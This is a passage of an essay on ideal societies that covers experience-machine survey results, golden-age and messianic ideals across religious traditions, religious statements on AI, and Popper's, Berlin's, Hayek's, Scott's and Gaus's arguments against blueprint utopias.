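These faults don't all count equally against the society itself. A utopia may seem dull because its description has no plot, or alien because of the reader's own habits, as the year 2000 would to the Americans of 1800 whom Yudkowsky imagines seeing it. But Bellamy's Boston seems uniform partly because everyone there must join the industrial army. When a utopia seems uniform, we can ask whether its rules would allow anyone to live differently. Even with few rules, living differently can be hard, as it is for Shevek on Anarres.

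Writers can keep a utopia from sounding uniform by leaving out the details. In a survey Karnofsky ran, the most popular utopia was one where people could do whatever they wanted as long as it didn't interfere with others, but he thinks such descriptions are hard to picture. Common-sense utopia is one such description. Readers can fill in its "wide range of groups and cultures" with whatever they already like, which may be part of why almost everyone would choose it over the present.

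### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, feeling that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, she wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick asks whether we should plug in for life.

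Nozick's experience machine would give us any experiences we wanted. If only experience matters, it is hard to see a reason to refuse it. Nozick thinks we would refuse, because we want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. For decades, many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. But the argument works only if most people prefer reality and the best explanation of their preference is that reality is good for them in itself.

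Felipe De Brigard tested the second claim in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. He told undergraduates to imagine learning that they had always been in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had not studied philosophy before.

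Dan Weijers then tried to find a neutral question. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013), he asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers later went back to asking people about themselves, adding a version in which all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and presented the results in a set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

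| Study | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in it, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in it, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in it, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, much happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
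| Weijers (2018) | Enter, with a happier life inside | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real, an attachment psychologists call *status quo bias*. This weakens Nozick's argument, because people who refuse the machine might be refusing any drastic change. But about half of those already inside chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about, and nearly all should have stayed if status quo bias were the full explanation. The groups were also very small. With 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 30% and 70%.

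The bias doesn't do much to support hedonism either. A hedonist who expected to be happier in Monaco would go, yet half the students stayed. They may have had a good reason, since leaving meant losing everyone they thought they knew. Weijers's 2018 results support this explanation, because the machine became much more popular when reality no longer contained participants' families and friends.

Weijers's slides also break down the 40-point difference between his Nozick and Boris questions. Removing distractions from the wording accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step tested status quo bias alone, though people may also care less about a stranger's status quo than about their own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third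 of those who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as worrying that it might break down. Löhr, in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found philosophers about as prone to such mistakes as everyone else.

Rowland's result is weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems. A hedonist should be indifferent when both lives are equally happy, but Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. He did ask them to explain their choices, though, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A bigger problem is that choosing reality in his story means giving up no happiness, so someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that reality matters should choose it to be safe. As with Moore's unseen beautiful world, we learn at most that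 reality counts for something. When the machine would have given Boris a much happier life, a small majority thought he should choose it.

### Changing the story

Omelas and the experience machine are useful because they are simple enough that we can change one detail at a time. That is much harder with a novel, which has hundreds of details. Novelists also need some of those details to cause trouble, because a society in which nothing goes wrong leaves them very little to write about. We should therefore expect fictional utopias to have a hidden victim or a war, whether or not real ones would.

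An author also decides whom we get to know. Le Guin describes the child's sores and its pleas to be let out. She could instead have written about a citizen who freed the child, and described the thousands of children who fell ill when the city lost its good fortune. The facts about Omelas would be the same, but many readers would probably feel differently about staying. Those readers would have to decide which version misled them, and they couldn't do that from the stories alone.

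Readers' reactions also depend on when they live. The first readers of Bellamy's *Looking Backward* founded more than a hundred clubs to promote his ideas, while a reader who knows the history of the twentieth century may find his national army of workers sinister. She has evidence they lacked about what governments do with such power, so her reaction deserves more weight on that point. But it isn't clear that she is a better judge of whether equal incomes would be pleasant to live with.

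A reader who thought a good society only needed happy people may find that she wouldn't want to live in Huxley's *Brave New World*. To find the value she left out, she can imagine a different version of the book: the castes are equal, everyone can read Shakespeare, and deep and varied joy replaces soma, but the state still decides what everyone will want. If she would live in that society, a lack of freedom wasn't her reason for rejecting the original.

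## The ideal society in religious and non-Western traditions

Religious and philosophical traditions have their own ideal societies, and people have taken these much more seriously than the ones in novels. Rulers have claimed to be building them, and believers have killed and died to bring them closer. Within each tradition, people still disagree about what the ideal is and whether humans can do anything to reach it.

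### Lost golden ages

In the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic that scholars compiled around the first century BC, Confucius laments the state of his country and describes an earlier age he never saw, called *datong*, which modern writers usually translate as the Great Unity. In James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, reproduced in Chinese Text Project's *Li Yun*, people "did not love their parents only, nor treat as children only their own sons". They chose able and virtuous men for office and provided for orphans, childless people and the sick. Men had their work and women their homes. Nobody hoarded goods, and people left their outer doors open because there were no thieves.

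Then each family began to look after its own. Rulers left their states to their sons and built walls and moats, and good kings kept order through ritual and ranked duties, such as loyalty from ministers and submission from wives. Confucius calls this lesser condition Small Tranquillity. He says the Great Unity is his aim, but he doesn't explain how to return to it and spends most of the chapter on ritual. Some scholars suspect a Daoist source, because the passage makes ritual look like a symptom of decline.

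The reformer Kang Youwei moved the golden age into the future. He had written most of his *Book of Great Unity* by the early 1900s, though it appeared in full only in 1935, after his death. He thought history passes from disorder through a lesser peace to the Great Unity, which people would reach by abolishing the boundaries between them, including nations, classes, private property and the family. Men and women would sign renewable marriage contracts lasting at most a year, and public institutions would raise the children. Kang also wanted to abolish racial differences. He expected dark-skinned peoples to disappear through migration and intermarriage, and proposed sterilizing some of them. He believed that attempting these changes too early would cause chaos, so he kept most of the book to himself. In 1949 Mao Zedong remarked that Kang had never found the way to reach the Great Unity.

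Chapter 80 of the *Daodejing*, which tradition attributes to Laozi, describes a small country with few people. They own tools that could do the work of ten or a hundred men but don't use them. They have boats and carriages but no reason to ride in them, and they go back to keeping records with knotted cords. They enjoy their food and are comfortable in their homes. They can hear the roosters and dogs of the next country, yet they grow old and die without ever visiting it. A ruler brings this about by doing less. Some readers take the chapter as a literal proposal, and others as a rebuke to kings who fought one another for land and subjects.

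The Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta, a discourse in the Buddhist canon, describes both a lost golden age and a future one. According to the introduction to *The Wheel-turning Emperor*, people once lived for 80,000 years, but lifespans have fallen to 100 years as conduct has worsened, and will fall to ten. The decline starts when a king fails to give property to the poor, and poverty leads to theft. The king gives one thief money to start a business, and others steal hoping for the same. He then turns to beheading thieves, so they arm themselves and begin to kill.

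At the lowest point, people slaughter each other for seven days. A few hide in the wilderness, come out overjoyed to find one another alive, and resolve to stop killing. Their children live to 20, their grandchildren to 40, and eventually people live for 80,000 years again. By that time the land is rich, with towns so close together that a cock could fly from one to the next. Then the next Buddha, Metteyya, appears.

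Human conduct drives every step of the decline and the recovery in the story, but nobody can summon Metteyya, the future Buddha. In *Maitreya and the Wheel-turning King*, Anālayo (2014) translated a Chinese version of the discourse and studied its prophecy of Metteyya. Another Chinese version describes the decline and recovery but does not include the prophecy, so Metteyya may be a later addition to a story about how poverty and violence worsen each other.

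### Waiting for God, or for the right ruler

Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, ended his code of law with an account of the messianic age that leaves out most of the miracles. In Chabad's translation of the *Mishneh Torah*, the wolf that lies down with the lamb is an allegory for Israel living safely beside its former enemies, and the only real change is freedom from foreign rule. Delights will be as common as dust, and the whole world will be occupied with knowing God. Maimonides insists that this plenty is a means. In the laws of repentance, translated in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Repentance*, he says that the ultimate reward for keeping the commandments is life in the world to come, not prosperity and peace.

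Maimonides also says how to recognize the Messiah. A king from David's line who studies the Torah, makes Israel observe it and fights its wars is presumed to be the Messiah, and success confirms it. He doesn't need to perform signs or wonders. In the translation hosted by Fordham University, the sages accept one such leader until he is killed, and then conclude that he wasn't the Messiah. The test works only afterwards, so it is little help to anyone deciding whether to follow a leader.

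In the translation printed by Commentary, Maimonides tells people to wait for the Messiah rather than calculate the date of his coming. Yet his Messiah works through politics and war, in which people can take part. Albertini's *Peace and War in Moses Maimonides and Immanuel Kant* stresses the decisive responsibility Maimonides gives to human beings. Other Jewish authorities expected much more divine intervention. According to a note in MyCheder's *Mishneh Torah (Moznaim)*, his contemporary the Ra'avad and many other commentators disputed his claim that so little would change in the messianic age.

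Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote *The City of God* after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, denied that any earthly society could be perfect. He believed that those who love God and those who love themselves live together in every city until the end of the world. In one of his examples, even a conscientious judge tortures an innocent man because he has no other way to learn the truth. Augustine thought earthly peace was worth having, but that full happiness exists only in the next life.

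Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, contains a prophecy that the saints will reign with Christ for a thousand years. Augustine at first hoped for such a reign on earth, but later interpreted it as the present age of the Church. Many Christians continued to expect an earthly reign. In 1534 radical Protestants took over the German city of Münster to prepare for Christ's return, and introduced common property and polygamy before an army retook it the next year. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants believed Christ would return only after a thousand years of improvement, which gave them a reason to campaign against slavery and drink. Those who expect him before the thousand years have less reason to think that reform can perfect society.

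Al-Farabi, who wrote in Baghdad and Syria in the tenth century, thought people could build the ideal city if they had the right ruler. He combined Plato's philosopher-king with the Islamic idea of a prophet. His virtuous city is like a healthy body in which every organ serves the heart. Its ruler directs everyone towards true happiness, which the soul enjoys fully only after leaving the body. The same order could cover a nation or the whole inhabited world. If no one person has all the qualities a ruler needs, several can share the task. Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century historian, regarded the philosophers' city as a hypothetical case that hardly ever occurs.

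### Ubuntu and sumak kawsay

*Ubuntu*, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, means something like humanity, and people often explain it with the proverb that a person is a person through other persons. Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, called social harmony the greatest good. Ubuntu sets a standard for how people treat each other but doesn't specify how society should be designed. By that standard, the contented descendants who feel no need for friends would have lost most of what makes them persons. Anyone can bring the ideal closer by sharing or forgiving.

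South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 called for ubuntu in place of victimization, and judges cited ubuntu in 1995 when they abolished the death penalty. The philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that ubuntu was an elite project that no longer fitted the way most Africans live. Christian Gade found that writers began to explain ubuntu through the proverb "a person is a person through other persons" only in the 1990s, so at least that formulation is recent.

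*Sumak kawsay* is a Kichwa phrase for living well or fully, usually translated into Spanish as *buen vivir*. It describes a community that has enough and whose members live in balance with each other and the land, without aiming for endless growth. Ecuador's 2008 constitution made it a national goal and gave nature legal rights. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied on those rights to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest.

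Sumak kawsay was harder to apply to oil. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave a large oil field under Yasuní National Park untouched if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half the field's expected earnings. By 2013 donors had paid about $13 million, and he let the drilling go ahead, arguing that the oil revenue would fight poverty. Carlos Viteri Gualinga, a Kichwa anthropologist whose essays had helped make sumak kawsay known, chaired the legislative committee that backed Correa. Indigenous organizations protested. In 2023 about 59% of voters chose to stop the drilling, but the government closed very few wells by the court's one-year deadline.

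Correa and his opponents could both appeal to the constitution, because it promised an end to poverty and harmony with nature without ranking them. The ideal may still be workable, since a country that depended less on oil might have kept to it, and Ecuador's voters did eventually vote to protect the forest.

### Where the ideals conflict

| | Material goods | Rank | Nature | Who brings it about |
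|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Unity | Enough for all, no hoarding | Office by merit, separate roles for the sexes | Hardly mentioned | No route back given |
| Kang | Abundance from machines | Equality of class and sex, racial differences removed | Eventually, kindness to animals | People, in stages |
| Laozi 80 | Few wants, labor-saving tools unused | A ruler who interferes little | People stay close to the land | A ruler who does less |
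| Cakkavatti Sutta | Great wealth and long life | A righteous king | A land crowded with towns | Better conduct, then a Buddha |
| Maimonides | Delights like dust | A king | Keeps its ordinary course | God, through a human king |
| Augustine | A modest earthly peace | Accepted until the end | Part of God's good creation | God alone |
| Al-Farabi | Whatever happiness requires | Strict order under the ruler | Hardly mentioned | A philosopher-prophet |
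| Ubuntu | Sharing | Equal dignity, often with respect for elders | Secondary to human ties | Everyone |
| Sumak kawsay | Enough, not growth | Community, several nations in one state | Has rights of its own | Communities and the state |

Hardly any of these authors would accept a society with avoidable hunger or killing. Several of them also treat wealth as useful only for something higher. Common-sense utopia also has peace and plenty, but it includes a personal freedom that the older texts mostly lack. Al-Farabi counts a city where everyone does as they please among the ignorant cities, although he admits that philosophers might grow up there.

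Beyond what these ideals share, carrying out one would often destroy another. Kang's world government would abolish Laozi's small country, and his machines would do the work that Laozi's people prefer to do by hand. Kang would also object to al-Farabi's ranks, and he wanted to dissolve the household, where women stay in the Great Unity. The disagreement about what human effort can achieve matters most in practice. If Augustine is right, trying to perfect society is dangerous because it can't succeed, but a reader of the Cakkavatti Sutta could say that a king who neglects the poor is already causing society's decline.

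### What religious bodies have said about a future with AI

The Catholic Church has produced the most detailed statements. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, warns against what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the belief that technology alone can solve every problem. It repeats an earlier pope's question of whether progress makes people "more mature spiritually", more responsible and readier to help the weakest. By this measure, a rich and happy civilization could still have failed. The document says the danger that AI could threaten human survival "demands serious attention", but calls the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing. It also describes turning to AI for the meaning that only God can give as idolatry.

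The Vatican also holds that an AI that seemed intelligent would still only be performing functions, and that no AI can be a moral agent or feel empathy. If this is right, a galaxy full of apparently joyful digital minds might contain no one who experiences anything.

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) presents humanity with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. OSV News reports that he defends adopting AI more slowly at times, and objects that a "more moral AI" isn't enough if only a few people decide what is moral. He cites Tolkien to say that our task is to do what good we can in our own years, not to master all the tides of the world. First Things' *A Boomer, But An Augustinian* connects the encyclical to Augustine, whose account of two cities left no room for political utopianism.

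Other faiths have mostly stated their views at joint meetings. In April 2026 the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities (2026) brought OpenAI and Anthropic together in New York with Sikh, Hindu, Baha'i, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Christian participants, as the first step towards shared principles. Rabbi Diana Gerson, a participant, pointed out that religious communities rank their priorities differently (InfoCom, 2026). The Latter-day Saints, for example, already allow AI as a tool for learning but not as a substitute for divine inspiration. Dylan Baker, a critic quoted by Mediafax, thinks that talk of making AI moral lets everyone avoid asking whether to build it.

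In August, religious leaders from 30 countries promised to keep AI in the service of humanity, according to IANS's *Faith leaders reject religion-fuelled hate* (2026). The World Council of Churches signed a call to halt the use of AI in military kill chains, according to Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*. On 7 October the Muslim Council of Elders asked for religious leaders to have a larger part in shaping policy on AI and climate, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported (2026). ABP Live's opinion article *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* argues from a Hindu perspective that the real challenge is to cultivate wiser human minds.

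These statements are mainly about how people should use AI now. Almost anyone, including people who want opposite futures, can endorse human dignity and the service of humanity, so the signatures are weak evidence that the faiths share a long-term ideal.

### How much the agreement proves

Many of the older texts were not written independently, so their agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be. Maimonides admired al-Farabi, who drew on Plato. Augustine read the same Hebrew prophets as Maimonides, and Kang knew Buddhist and Western ideas as well as the Confucian classics. Tutu was a Christian archbishop, and the people who put sumak kawsay into Ecuador's constitution had worked with environmentalists and critics of economic growth.

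The choice of texts can also make traditions seem to agree. Someone who looks for ideal societies will tend to pick the peaceful ones. In Norse mythology, the chosen dead in Valhalla fight each other every day, recover, and feast together every night. A list that included Valhalla would look much less harmonious. Most of the authors whose work survives were also educated men, and some advised rulers. The ideal in the *Book of Rites* includes wives' submission, which wives might have left out if they had written it.

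Shared human needs explain the rest of the agreement fairly well. Hunger and violence are bad for nearly everyone, on any theory of wellbeing, so agreement about them is probably trustworthy. But as with the wide agreement about health and wealth, we can't use it to work out what a civilization should do once everyone is fed and safe.

Most of these ideals have stricter requirements for how people live than for how large a civilization is. Laozi's villagers want nothing beyond their own country, so someone who shares their ideal has no obvious reason to think a billion such countries vastly better than one. That person would still reject common-sense utopia, with its science and its travel between worlds. Maimonides might accept its abundance, but only as a means to knowing God, so he would ask whether its people were occupied with that.

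If the highest good lies outside history, as Augustine held, a splendid civilization and a mediocre one may be worth almost the same unless they differ in how many people are saved. A Christian who thinks every saved soul adds equal value could hold a linear view and want as many people as the stars can support. Augustine himself thought God had already fixed the number of the saved, enough to replace the fallen angels and perhaps more, so settling the stars could not increase it. A Buddhist could similarly judge a future by how many beings awaken, and might care little how long or how comfortably they had lived.

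Kang thought the citizens of the Great Unity, freed from ordinary suffering, would go on to seek immortality, then Buddhahood, and would finally roam the heavens. People who want only a valley of their own could be ideal partners in moral trade, but someone who shared Kang's hope of abolishing every border could not agree to let them keep it.

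## The case against designing an ideal society

Kang Youwei hid most of his plan for the Great Unity because he expected chaos if people tried it too early, but the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper thought there would never be a right time for such a plan. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), written during the Second World War, Popper blamed Plato, Hegel and Marx for ideas that had helped totalitarian states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Plato partly modelled his ideal city on Sparta, whose priorities were little more than internal stability and military strength.

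### Why a blueprint needs force

Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in 1947, uses "Utopianism" for the view that rational politics must begin with a blueprint of the ideal state and a plan of the route to it. His argument against this view runs as follows:

1. Nobody can establish by science or pure reason which ultimate ends are right.
2. People will therefore disagree about the ideal society, and argument won't always settle their disagreements.
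3. Building an ideal society takes a long time, and the effort is wasted unless the aim stays the same throughout.
4. People's ideas tend to change during a period of great social change.
5. So the planners can keep to their aim only by crushing rivals and silencing critics.

Popper's conclusion may not follow, because people who disagree about ends can also vote, compromise or live apart. He could answer that voters can reverse a decision at the next election, while a plan that needs fifty years of obedience can't allow that. His argument is therefore strongest against plans in which everyone must take part for a long time, such as Kang's abolition of nations and families, and weaker against a commune that people may leave.

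Popper would rather have governments fight evils that people can already see, for example by guaranteeing a minimum income to fight poverty and building hospitals to fight disease. He thinks people agree about such evils fairly easily because the victims can describe them. This is convincing for hunger and war, but less so for cases like abortion and factory farming. Opponents of each see a catastrophe that most other people deny, and fetuses and chickens can't describe what happens to them.

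Popper also objects to sacrificing one generation for later ones, because the same reasoning would justify sacrificing each later generation for the one after it. That is a good objection to making people miserable for the sake of the future, but not to ordinary saving. If every generation gives up a tenth of its income to make the next twice as rich, every generation after the first is better off than if nobody had saved. A total utilitarian would reject Popper's further claim that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness.

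*The Open Society* also argues that redesigning a whole society makes it hard to learn from mistakes. A blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", as quoted in *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 article in Partisan Review. Rulers who discourage criticism will find it hard to learn that their plan is hurting people. Even honest rulers can't tell which of many simultaneous changes did the damage. Ten reforms that a country may adopt or reject make 1,024 possible combinations, and a country that adopts all ten at once sees the results of only one.

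Popper's alternative is *piecemeal engineering*, which means changing one institution at a time, watching what happens and correcting mistakes. A new kind of insurance or a prison reform can affect the whole country without remaking it. He feared that people who long for a beautiful world would have no patience for this. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he wrote that such people, with the best intentions of making heaven on earth, succeed only in making it a hell.

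He wasn't against ambition, though. He pointed out that people had achieved many ideals once dismissed as impossible, such as keeping the peace within a country without tyranny. He saw no reason why an international court and police force couldn't do the same between countries.

### Goods that exclude each other

Popper's planners fail partly because people disagree with them. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that a perfect society would be impossible even if everyone were wise and willing. Berlin (1988), in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, argues from these premises:

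1. People pursue many ends that are valuable in themselves, including liberty, equality, justice and mercy.
2. Some of these ends exclude each other by their nature. Total liberty for the powerful leaves the weak without a decent life, and rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy.
3. Choosing between them can therefore mean a loss that nothing makes good.

Isaiah Berlin concluded that a society in which all good things exist together is "conceptually incoherent", not merely out of reach. In *Conflicts of values*, Bernard Williams credits him with showing that we can't conceive of ending all conflict between values without losing some value. Berlin also thought it was dangerous to believe in such a society, because someone who expects to make humanity happy forever can justify any number of deaths along the way, even though only the deaths are certain.

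Berlin's conclusion rules out a perfect future, but there could still be a best one. Suppose a society can have any mixture of liberty and equality as long as the two shares add up to no more than 1, and suppose its value is the product of the two shares. No society can have both in full, yet an even split scores 0.25, more than any other mixture. Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future only has to be better than nearly all the alternatives, so it could contain painful compromises.

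Their scale works only if such compromises can be ranked. Berlin often writes as if some can't be, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account of plural values as ambiguous and in places obscure, so it is hard to be sure how strong a claim he meant to make.

A civilization spread over many worlds could also avoid some of the conflicts between values by having merciful societies in one place and strictly just ones in another. But each person would still have only one life, and some choices would cover everyone, such as whether any society may stop its children from leaving.

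### What planners don't know

Even if everyone agreed on the mixture, someone would have to produce it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that the best use of resources depends on particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. He also argues that these circumstances change constantly, that only the people on the spot know about them, and that statistics can't convey this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter. He concludes that a central authority can't make the best use of what people know, and must leave many decisions to them. Hayek was writing about economies, but many people have since applied his argument to social planning in general.

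People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thinks they can learn enough from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know what happened.

Some of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is easier to collect now. A taxi company with an app can see where all its drivers are. But a factory manager's sense of which worker would be good at a new job isn't in any database, and by the time someone had recorded it, the job might be gone. Prices reflect only the demands of people who can pay, which is a gap in the other half of his argument that matters for the far future. People who will live in a thousand years can't bid for anything today, and neither can animals.

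Hayek's argument is also compatible with designing the rules under which people make their own plans, and he wanted more of that. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he complained that socialists had won over the intellectuals by having the courage to be utopian, while defenders of free markets offered only small adjustments to the existing order. He wrote that they lacked "a liberal Utopia", meaning a picture of a free society bold enough to excite people. Robert Nozick later proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked, which is closer to Hayek's liberal Utopia than to Bellamy's industrial army.

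### Moving Tanzania into villages

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examines what happens when states ignore local knowledge. His cases include Soviet collectivization, the building of Brasília and the resettlement of rural Tanzania. He argues that the worst disasters combine four things: a state that simplifies society in order to count and control it, leaders with great confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist.

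Tanzania is a revealing case because its president, Julius Nyerere, seems to have meant well. In 1967 he made *ujamaa*, a Swahili word for familyhood, the basis of national policy. Most rural people lived on scattered farms, and he wanted them to move into villages where they could farm together and have schools, clinics and clean water. At first he insisted nobody could be forced to join. Few people moved, and in late 1973 he ordered people to live in villages. Officials loaded families onto trucks, and sometimes burned or knocked down their houses so they couldn't go back.

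Scott estimates that at least five million people moved. Official figures for the village population rose from about 2 million in 1973 to about 13 million a few years later, partly because some existing settlements became registered villages. Planners liked to put the new villages along roads, where officials could reach them. By Scott's account, roughly 60% were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable plots. Farmers who had spread their risks over several kinds of soil they knew could no longer do so.

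Food production fell, and the country spent 1.2 billion shillings on imported food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere remarked that the money would have bought a cow for every family. Drought was also to blame, and it is hard to say how much of the shortage the resettlement caused. The villages did make it easier to provide services, and many more children went to school. But within about six years the government had moved from persuasion to compulsion, much as Popper's argument would lead us to expect when people don't want what the planners want for them.

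Critics of *Seeing Like a State* object that Scott chose schemes that had failed. His cases don't show how often grand schemes fail, because he could have found a handful of disasters even if most schemes succeeded. To show that his four conditions cause disaster, he would also need to look for cases where all four were present and no disaster followed.

The eradication of smallpox is a success to weigh against his cases. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against the disease, which was then infecting more than 10 million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The campaign had a single worldwide goal, but its staff changed their methods as they learned, vaccinating around each outbreak and relying less on mass vaccination. It also attacked a concrete evil, so Popper could cite it in support of his view.

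The objection about selection doesn't weaken Scott's account of how the Tanzanian scheme went wrong. If officials had asked the farmers, they could have learned that the soil beside the road was poor. Scott doesn't draw Hayek's conclusion, because he thinks large-scale capitalism also removes local differences when doing so is profitable.

### When every improvement leads away from the best

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus questions the assumption behind piecemeal engineering that a reform which would be good as part of the ideal will usually look good on its own. He pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where neighbouring points are similar societies and height represents how just they are. If the landscape is one smooth hill, people can reach the summit by walking uphill, so they don't need an ideal to guide them. If the height of each point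 is unrelated to the heights of its neighbours, an ideal doesn't help either, because getting closer to the summit doesn't mean going higher. An ideal can help only in landscapes between these extremes, where there are several hills.

To see the difficulty, suppose a congested town is considering wider roads, a car-free centre and a tram network. It can make or undo one change at a time, and each combination of changes, including none, has a value.

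| Town | Value |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 |
| Wider roads | 60 |
| Car-free centre | 45 |
| Trams | 40 |
| Wider roads and car-free centre | 55 |
| Wider roads and trams | 52 |
| Car-free centre and trams | 90 |
| All three | 70 |

Closing the centre to cars makes things worse if people have no other way in, and trams lose money while everyone still drives. If the council tries each change separately, only wider roads look like an improvement. After that, any change made alone makes the town worse, so the council stops at 60. The best town was two changes away and is now three, because the council would also have to undo the road widening.

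The council might not know about the society that scores 90. People have a fair idea of what societies close to their own would be like, but they are mostly guessing about distant ones. Real societies also have far more than three features that could vary. With 20 yes-or-no features, there would be over a million possible societies, and only 20 of them would be one step away. The council therefore has to decide whether to take an improvement it is fairly sure of or give it up to pursue an ideal it may have got wrong, a decision Gaus calls "the Choice".

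Suppose that heading for the best town means closing the centre and then trying to build the trams, and that if the trams fall through the town is stuck at 45. With a probability *p* of finishing, this is better than widening the roads when

$$90p + 45(1-p) > 60$$

which means a chance of more than one in three. If the council thinks its chances are good, heading for the trams may be sensible. What worries Gaus is a society that keeps giving up certain improvements in justice for an ideal which, by its own members' lights, they don't understand well. He concludes that a society does better to contain many groups with different ideals, who explore different parts of the landscape and can learn from one another.

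Sixty years earlier, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had found a related problem. They showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may make things worse. For example, a monopolist's factory might pollute a river. Each unit costs $6 to make and does $4 of damage, so it costs society $10. The monopolist charges $10 and sells four units. Breaking up the monopoly would cut the price to $6 and raise sales to eight. Buyers value the four extra units at about $8 each on average, so society loses about $2 on each. Competition would be part of the ideal economy, but here it does harm unless someone also stops the pollution.

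In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that we can decide which of two societies is more just without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like, as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. He adds that knowing the ideal wouldn't be enough to decide, because the society closer to it may not be the more just one. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

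Sen is right that anyone who can fill in two rows of the town's table can rank those two towns without seeing the rest. But comparing only the towns within reach would lead the council to widen the roads. The philosopher A. John Simmons made this kind of objection to Sen, arguing that knowing which of two lower peaks is taller doesn't tell us where to go if we want to reach the highest one.

Sen's point also applies to Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. We can choose between two actions without knowing how good the best future would be. We need that benchmark only to say how much of the possible value we are likely to miss.

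### Replies on behalf of ideals

Many people reject utopias because they think human beings would never live up to them. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Utopophobia* (2020) that this is no objection to a theory of justice. A man could easily dance like a chicken in front of an audience, although he almost certainly won't. Similarly, people may be able to treat each other as justice requires and still be very unlikely to do so, in which case they are at fault rather than the standard.

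Estlund accepts that it would be foolish to design institutions on the assumption that people will be better than they are, so he defends ideals as truths about what would be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat a best feasible future, which is unlikely by definition, the same way. Estlund doesn't answer Popper, who granted that some ideals are achievable, or Hayek, who argued that planners would lack the knowledge they need however virtuous everyone was.

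The sociologist Erik Olin Wright tried to reduce the guesswork in imagining distant societies. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he studied existing institutions that embody part of an ideal, such as Wikipedia and the Mondragon worker cooperatives in Spain. One of his main examples is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where from 1989 residents met in neighbourhood assemblies to help decide how the city would spend its investment budget. The share of households with water connections rose from about 75% to 98% over the next decade or so. The city was also raising more in taxes, so the assemblies may not account for the whole increase.

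In Gaus's terms, such experiments are a way to explore the landscape of possible societies. Wright looked for institutions that worked, so his examples are biased toward success, the opposite of the bias in Scott's cases. The experiments also depend on the society around them. Mondragon sells on ordinary markets, so its success doesn't show how an economy made up entirely of cooperatives would perform. The many voluntary communities founded on utopian principles have the same limitation.

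Defenders of planning also point out that people die when nobody plans. When potato blight struck Ireland in 1845, the British government at first imported maize and paid for public works. In the summer of 1847 its soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, but it closed them that autumn and left local taxes to fund relief. Officials such as Charles Trevelyan believed that the government shouldn't interfere much with the food trade, and merchants continued to export food. About a million people died in the famine. This is strong evidence against relying on markets when the hungry have no money, but hardly evidence against Popper, who wanted governments to attack misery directly.

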